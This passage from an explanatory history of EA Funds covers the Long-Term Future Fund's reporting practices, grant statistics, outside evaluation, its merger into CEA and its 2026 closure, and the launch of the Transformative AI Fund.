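The workload also reduced reporting. After the report on grants made through 2021, Bergal stopped requiring detailed payout reports and moved to a public database of grants. She hoped that managers would still write about their decisions, but later thought it obvious that they would not without her encouragement. She also let applicants opt out of public reporting, which she believed brought in better opportunities. She thought both changes were worth it because they led to more good grants, though they reduced public understanding somewhat. The fund then covered 27 months in two combined reports.

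| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | July or early August 2023 | late May 2024 or later |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Value paid | $12.16M | $5.36M |
| Approval rate, all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Approval rate without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Grants explained at length | 15 (about 5%) | 6 (about 4%) |
| No public report, at the grantee's request | 52 grantees, $1.41M | 13 grantees, $0.53M |
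| Source | Long-Term Future Fund | Zhang and colleagues |

(The publication dates are estimates. The first report gives the fund's reserves on 3 July 2023, and Bergal called it recent on 2 August. The second mentions Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that Anthropic released in late May 2024.)

The approval rate halved, but the average grant stayed at $37,000 to $38,000. The fund had less money, so it made fewer grants, about 13 a month instead of 20.

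The longer write-ups are candid about the grantmakers' doubts. In the first report, Habryka explained a $220,000 stipend for Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher whose choice of research directions he had mostly disagreed with. Habryka had thought Turner's approach fruitless, but it produced more insight than he expected, and he considered it especially important to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong. Parikh described a $72,827 grant for a workshop in Japan run by the AI safety company Conjecture. He liked the idea of reaching senior Japanese researchers, but had concerns about Conjecture's leadership and suspected that the company might have paid for the workshop anyway. He estimated that these concerns made the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been.

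One write-up in the second report discusses Logan Smith, who had received $40,000 every six months for two years. His team used sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable features inside language models. Zhang and colleagues rank such work among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, but report that a senior researcher who read a draft objected strongly, finding Anthropic's similar work much more convincing. Zhang lacked the expertise to settle the matter. Another write-up covers a $17,000 top-up for an anonymous researcher studying the security of new biotechnology. Zhang thought it might be the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, but had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants because some people seemed to want anonymity only to avoid the annoyance of public funding.

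Zhang warned that the highlighted grants were probably not typical. Only about one grant in twenty was explained, so donors could see how the managers reasoned but could not judge the whole portfolio.

Donors also learned little about results. Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, complained that EA Funds did not report what its grants had achieved, and singled out $100,000 that the LTFF had given in 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. A reply, evidently from Habryka, pointed out that most software startups produce nothing much and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of engineering at market rates. He begged donors not to expect analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's from anyone trying to help the long-term future, saying that none exists. This is a fair answer about the difficulty of predicting results, but the fund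 could still have recorded what each project produced, as it did for a few grants in its second report.

Around the end of 2024, Zhang wrote that the fund had published nothing more recent than the report covering grants up to March 2024 and hoped to change that soon. No later LTFF payout report seems to exist. The EAIF's report for June 2023 to March 2024 included eight longer write-ups and, as an experiment, Zhang's personal opinions on some of them. Grantees who asked for anonymity received about 38% of the money it covered.

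### The EAIF's "principles-first" plan

Parikh, then interim chair of the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), said in September 2023 that he might change its strategy substantially, partly because of FTX and shifts in resources between causes. The plan was to focus on "principles-first" effective altruism, which promotes the movement's general ideas without assuming which cause they lead to. The fund said it would be more inclined to support research comparing causes, communities committed to impartial and ambitious altruism, and tools for better reasoning. It would be less inclined to fund movement building or infrastructure for a single cause. For instance, a group devoted only to AI safety would have found it harder to get a grant, though the fund did not announce a ban.

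One fund manager explained the plan in terms of comparative advantage. Open Philanthropy was putting more money into community building for particular causes, and it was so much larger than the EAIF that the share of funding for principles-first work would probably fall whatever the EAIF did. Zhang worried that the benefits of such work were diffuse and that managers and donors would therefore find it harder to tell whether the fund was succeeding.

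The grants up to March 2024 only partly fit the plan. The fund approved $168,000 for the research organisation Rethink Priorities to improve a model that compares the value of spending across causes, and $6,050 to free the philosopher Richard Chappell from teaching one course. But in June 2023, before the change, it also gave $233,000 for career advice and community building among British civil servants. The fund still called the strategy tentative when it published the report, and it is unclear how far the fund carried it out afterwards.

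### An outside evaluation, and the case that the LTFF filled gaps

Giving What We Can evaluated the LTFF in 2023 to decide whether to recommend it to donors. Its researchers asked the fund for information, then investigated the questions most likely to change their decision. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) reports that the fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. The researchers also found that the fund needed to respond faster and to record more, better and more varied reasoning for its grants. Like Bergal, they blamed both problems mainly on the difficulty of keeping up with applications.

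They recommended the LTFF and gave it half the budget of a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. The other half went to a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. In *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) judged that Longview's processes had less room for improvement, but found no good reason to think an extra dollar would do more at Longview's fund than at the LTFF.

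The endorsement was cautious. The researchers spent an average of ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, and had limited expertise in catastrophic risk. Giving What We Can and EA Funds were both part of EV, and Giving What We Can had started the Longview fund. The researchers recommended both funds partly because they knew of no clearly better option, and they had not yet examined a third fund open to ordinary donors, at the charity Founders Pledge.

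Townsend did find that money given to the LTFF had one advantage relevant to Zhang's argument about gaps. It was more likely to pay for projects that nobody else would fund. In his 2024 case for the Long-Term Future Fund, Zhang wrote that most large funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that others opened only at certain times or avoided controversial work. Manifund accepted small projects, but its applications were public and it could not guarantee that anyone with money would look at them. More than two-thirds of the researchers in a typical MATS (formerly SERI MATS) cohort applied to the LTFF. Bergal estimated in 2023 that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes.

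This is good evidence that many of the fund's applicants had few other places to go, though it does not show that their projects were worth funding. The LTFF itself also failed to fill part of this gap. Zhang listed urgent grants among the field's needs, but conceded that the fund's response times varied too much to provide them reliably. In January 2022 people had talked seriously about replacing the fund, but he noted that many of the proposed replacements had not materialised. In his 2023 appeal on Manifund, Zhang had suggested how the fund might be contributing to this: a mediocre funder that was "good enough" could choke off competition.

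## The merger into CEA and the closing of the Long-Term Future Fund

### Why EV released its projects

EA Funds was not a separate charity, so it needed a new legal entity to operate under once EV decided to close. In November 2023 the trustees of EV's British charity decided to turn all its projects into independent organisations and take on no new ones, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025). They expected the charity to wind down afterwards.

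Effective Ventures (EV) announced the plan together with a settlement that ended its financial dealings with FTX. Its two charities had paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. EV said the money had come from FTX or from donors who supported this use of it, so new donations would not go towards the settlement.

EV had also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, read a very large volume of messages and files, and found no sign that EV's staff, project leaders or trustees had known of Bankman-Fried's fraud. EV published no further details, citing legal privilege and the privacy of people who had spoken in confidence, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone at EV had weaker grounds for suspicion. The British charity regulator opened its own inquiry in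 2023. *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry* reports that the regulator found the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's money.

After the FTX settlement, EV wanted to decentralise. It wrote that the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of centralisation much more obvious, and that its established projects would do better with structures designed for them. It did not list those drawbacks, but the settlement illustrates one. Because the same two charities held every project, a claim over one donor's gifts gave donors to all the projects reason to worry about where their money would go.

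EV expected the process to take one to two years. The Centre for the Governance of AI left in November 2024, the research group Forethought in February 2025, and 80,000 Hours at the end of March. EV also sold Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that it had bought in 2022 for educational events. EV received £6M in November 2025, after writing £8.6M off its value.

### The case for joining CEA

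EA Funds was poorly equipped to operate alone. It had an eight-figure turnover and made grants in several countries, each with its own rules, yet it had only two full-time employees and little operational expertise. On 30 April 2025, Caleb Parikh, CEA's chief executive Zachary Robinson and its chief of staff Oscar Howie announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that EA Funds would leave EV as part of CEA.

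They argued that EA Funds was most likely to survive inside CEA, which was already building its own finance, legal and operations teams. Together, the two would need only one set of legal entities. The merger also suited CEA's strategy of taking more responsibility for the movement. EA Funds could reach donors directly, which would reduce the movement's dependence on Open Philanthropy. CEA could also point to the grants as an example of effective altruism at work.

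The practical argument was the stronger one. Most of EA Funds' running costs had long been payments to EV for work that EA Funds could not do itself, and it would have had to replace all of that work. But the authors compared the merger only with staying in EV, which was closing, and with full independence, and did not discuss finding a different host.

They admitted two main drawbacks, the first of which was centralisation. Robinson had written EV's 2023 announcement, which promised decentralisation, and was now bringing a grantmaker into the movement's central organisation. He and his co-authors acknowledged that projects competing with CEA might find it harder to get money, and that grantmakers employed there might favour CEA's interests "in a way we cannot entirely eliminate". They responded that CEA's goal was to improve the world, not to protect its programmes from competition, and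 that they would welcome other good funders. This response stated their intentions but included no independent check for rejected competitors.

The other drawback was reduced focus. CEA and EA Funds had separated in 2020, after operational and communications mistakes at EA Funds, partly so that each could focus on fewer things. The authors believed that CEA had since become much better at running things, but many of the same people were working on the merger and the exit from EV at the same time.

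### What the ring-fence protected

Each fund's money stayed restricted to that fund's grants. CEA could not move a donation from the LTFF to the EAIF or spend it on CEA's own programmes, and EA Funds would not make grants towards CEA's operating costs. Open Philanthropy would continue to pay for EA Funds' operations, now through its support for CEA. It no longer funded the grants themselves, and that support had ended with the 2023 matching offer.

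CEA would have some say in how the ring-fenced funds were run. Fund managers would still recommend grants, but CEA would review them for legal compliance and other risks, as EV had done. CEA's leaders would also share decisions about the funds' staff and processes. The overlap was greatest at the EAIF, since CEA already ran a Community Building Grants programme for local and national groups. A year later, EA Funds was advertising for one person to lead both the EAIF and that programme. Their budgets would remain separate, but a group that fell out with that person could lose its chance of funding from either.

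The most immediate effect on applicants was a delay in payment. EA Funds continued to accept and evaluate applications, but EV and CEA stopped processing new grant recommendations from 1 June to 31 July 2025, and successful applicants could not receive money until August. The cut-off for requests was 9 May, nine days after the announcement, and anyone who applied the next day would have to wait nearly twelve weeks for processing to begin.

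### A merger inside EV

EA Funds and CEA had planned to merge and leave EV on 1 July 2025. They merged that day but remained in EV. In January 2024, CEA had expected its exit to take 12 to 24 months. Its report on 2025, published in early 2026, gave a new target of early to mid-2026. When the report came out, CEA, which now included EA Funds, was the last project in EV.

A reader asked why CEA should leave EV if it would be the only organisation left there. CEA replied that it wanted a structure designed for one organisation. For example, EV's structure required a chief executive in each country, while the new structure would need only one in total.

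There seems to be no announcement that CEA has completed its exit. In August 2026, Effective Ventures still listed a board and a chief executive for the British charity, but this does not show whether CEA had left, because the charity could continue to exist after its last project left while it closed its affairs.

### New leadership and "maintenance mode"

In mid-2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism advertised for a Director of EA Funds, who would report to Robinson. EA Funds was then distributing $10–20M a year, and CEA wanted someone who could increase that more than tenfold. The existing leadership would stay until the new director arrived. Loïc Watine took the job in January 2026. He had been Chief Research and Policy Officer at Innovations for Poverty Action, a nonprofit that tests anti-poverty programmes. Parikh continued to lead the LTFF.

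CEA's report on 2025 presented the Animal Welfare Fund as a model for the others. Under Karolina Sarek, its full-time chair, the fund had published a three-year strategy, begun to look for projects itself and raised $9.9M, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. The other three funds had been "in maintenance mode pending leadership hires". They were still making grants, but CEA was leaving their strategy and growth to people it had not yet hired.

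The same report said that CEA expected to relaunch the LTFF with a new scope and name. The merger announcement already included a promise, added in an edit, that CEA would consider renaming any fund whose staff or methods changed sharply. A footnote gave the LTFF as the most likely case.

### Why the LTFF closed

On 11 August 2026 (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026), Parikh announced that he and the other LTFF managers were stepping back and that the fund would close. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35M in total.

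Accounts differ slightly on who decided to close the fund. Parikh wrote that the managers did, because donors had trusted them personally. EA Funds' official notice, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, attributes the decision to EA Funds itself. Both accounts could be true. CEA had been planning a successor for months, and by the spring Watine was recruiting a full-time leader for grants on catastrophic risk. The managers' departure probably determined when and how the old fund closed, but it was unlikely to last much longer under that name and team anyway.

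Parikh gave several reasons for closing the LTFF, and noted that other managers might not share them all. The fund had started when few others funded AI safety. Larger grantmakers now ran high-volume programmes for technical research, policy and career changes, and donors who had grown rich at AI companies were looking for ways to give away billions of dollars. He and his colleagues also had other work that they thought was more valuable. Oliver Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders could choose grants together.

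Another reason was friction with CEA. Most LTFF grants caused CEA no difficulty, but many of the ones Parikh was most excited about did. These grants went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy, which made them legally complex or risky for CEA's reputation. Parikh wrote in the EA Funds closure post that over time he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". He thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for CEA, but not one he wanted to make himself.

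This is the most direct evidence of the merger's downsides. The merger's planners had warned that grantmakers might favour CEA's own programmes, whereas Parikh described avoiding projects that could cause CEA trouble. That weakened one of the LTFF's main appeals to donors. In 2024 its managers had asked for money partly because they could support work that Open Philanthropy avoided over public relations concerns. It is unclear how much of the restriction was new, because EV's lawyers had also restricted the fund, and Parikh did not count the grants he had given up or compare EV and CEA as hosts.

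### How the managers divided the balance

The LTFF had about $3.7M left. Its managers kept control of three-quarters, about $2.8M, and gave the remaining $0.9M or so to a new CEA fund for AI safety.

The closure post seems to combine two drafts of this plan. In one, which still contains the placeholder "[new fund]", the whole balance goes to the new fund, and LTFF managers decide how to distribute up to three-quarters of it. In the other, the LTFF spends the three-quarters itself, on existing applicants and through Lightcone Commons, and gives the new fund only the remaining quarter. The split and the decision-makers are the same in both drafts.

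Most of the managers' share was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Habryka's launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, put the LTFF's contribution at about $2M, which would leave roughly $0.8M for people applying through the fund's normal process.

On the platform, evaluators list projects in the order they would fund them and mark how much each should get before money would be better spent on the next. Funders can make their own lists or rank the evaluators they trust. If several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. For example, if the LTFF has $2M and would give a project up to $100,000, and another funder has $6M and would give up to $150,000, the LTFF pays $25,000 of the first $100,000 and the other funder pays $75,000. The other funder then pays the last $50,000 alone. Funders can see almost all the evaluations,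 and how their money would be spent, before they commit.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25M. The funders included Jaan Tallinn, an early donor to AI safety, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. Applications were due by 22 August and recommendations by 22 October. There seems to be no public list of the resulting grants.

The arrangement served the LTFF's donors in one important way, because people they had chosen to trust would still decide where most of the money went. Lightcone Commons had also imported almost every LTFF application that the applicant agreed to share, so the round included the kind of small project the fund had specialised in.

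It also meant that the LTFF was putting money into a platform founded by one of its managers. Lightcone waived its usual fees on the contribution, 3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that the more important bias concerned who received the grants, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable if people acknowledged it. Even with the fees waived, the platform benefited from the contribution, because the LTFF was supplying roughly a tenth of the money in the first round, and a larger round makes a new platform more attractive to other funders and applicants.

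### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the day it announced the closure. The new fund's head, Lowe Lundin, had run the AI grantmaking programme at the Astralis Foundation and led a group of donors called the Meta Charity Funders. Parikh became an adviser. He had not wanted to hand over the LTFF's name, because he thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team should earn its own reputation.

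The new fund concentrates on technical AI safety and AI governance. It will consider a few grants on subjects such as digital sentience, but will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists a typical grant range of $10,000 to $150,000. Like the LTFF, the fund accepts applications from individuals and organisations at any time.

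EA Funds based its case for small grants on a forecast by Nan Ransohoff, whose essay is quoted in the launch announcement. She estimated that wealth from AI could add $37–100B a year to what donors intend to give. EA Funds argued that the field has too few organisations to use such sums and that more people would found them if early money were easier to get. It wrote that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. If the forecast is right, the small grants must come before the money, since new organisations take time to grow. If the money does not arrive, some of these organisations may struggle to find their next funder.

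The fund promised regular public reports, initially every quarter, with the first due before the end of 2026. It called quick and reliable responses a top priority but declined to promise a specific response time until it could meet one. The LTFF had been less cautious and often missed the deadlines it promised on its application forms.

Giving What We Can did not transfer its recommendation of the LTFF to the new fund. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the team and scope had changed, so the earlier evaluation no longer applied. Giving What We Can planned to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, once there were grants to examine. Longview was also closing the other fund that Giving What We Can recommended in this area. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements in 2026, but only one, a nuclear policy fund, was available and ready for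 evaluation. There were more large funders, as Parikh said, but ordinary donors who wanted an independently evaluated fund for catastrophic risks had fewer options than in 2023.

### Full-time or part-time grantmakers

CEA and Parikh drew opposite lessons from the LTFF. Watine wrote in his spring update that funds need dedicated, full-time leaders to reach their potential. Someone has to develop a strategy, look for projects, build trust with donors and explain decisions, he wrote, and "without that, important things slip". He acknowledged that some applicants had waited too long and that the funds had done too little fundraising.

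Parikh doubted that a shortage of evaluators' time was the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thought the field more urgently needed people who could notice and act on important ideas that others had overlooked. He believed full-time grantmakers spend too little time doing technical work or building organisations to develop that judgement. He also thought they find it harder to change their minds, because they have past commitments and must seek out criticism that they couldn't avoid in practical work. The LTFF had therefore relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded.

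CEA's evidence is the growth of the Animal Welfare Fund, which Watine said went from roughly $3M to $10M a year after it gained full-time leadership. This is good evidence that a dedicated leader can help a fund raise money, but it comes from a single fund in a different field, and other things may have contributed. The merger alone does not explain the growth, because EA Funds hired the fund's full-time chair while EA Funds was still a separate project under Parikh, according to the trustees' report. Raising more money also does not show that the grants were better. Watine credited the fund with helping billions of animals but did not compare its grants with those a part-time team would have made.

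Parikh argued from experience and gave no data. His argument is hard to test against the LTFF's record, because the fund rarely followed up on results. The fund's history does support Watine's point about administration, since Bergal had blamed much of the LTFF's slowness on its reliance on evaluators with other jobs.

The two positions overlap. Parikh accepted that small grants inside CEA benefit from "focused, dedicated capacity", and Watine expected part-time managers to remain useful for their expertise and contacts. A full-time leader could run the process while part-time specialists judged the applications. They still disagreed about who should have the final say on an unusual project.

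It is also unclear how fully the new fund will test CEA's view. In August 2026 EA Funds introduced Lundin as "full-time Head of Fund". The launch announcement in November left "full-time" out of his title but still promised a full-time team. EA Funds gave no reason for the change.

A fairer comparison may be possible, because the LTFF's managers could pass promising applications to Lundin's team as well as to Lightcone Commons. If both groups assessed enough of the same projects, their choices would show whether practitioners and professional grantmakers favour different work. Finding out whose choices were better would take years, and someone would have to record what the projects achieved.
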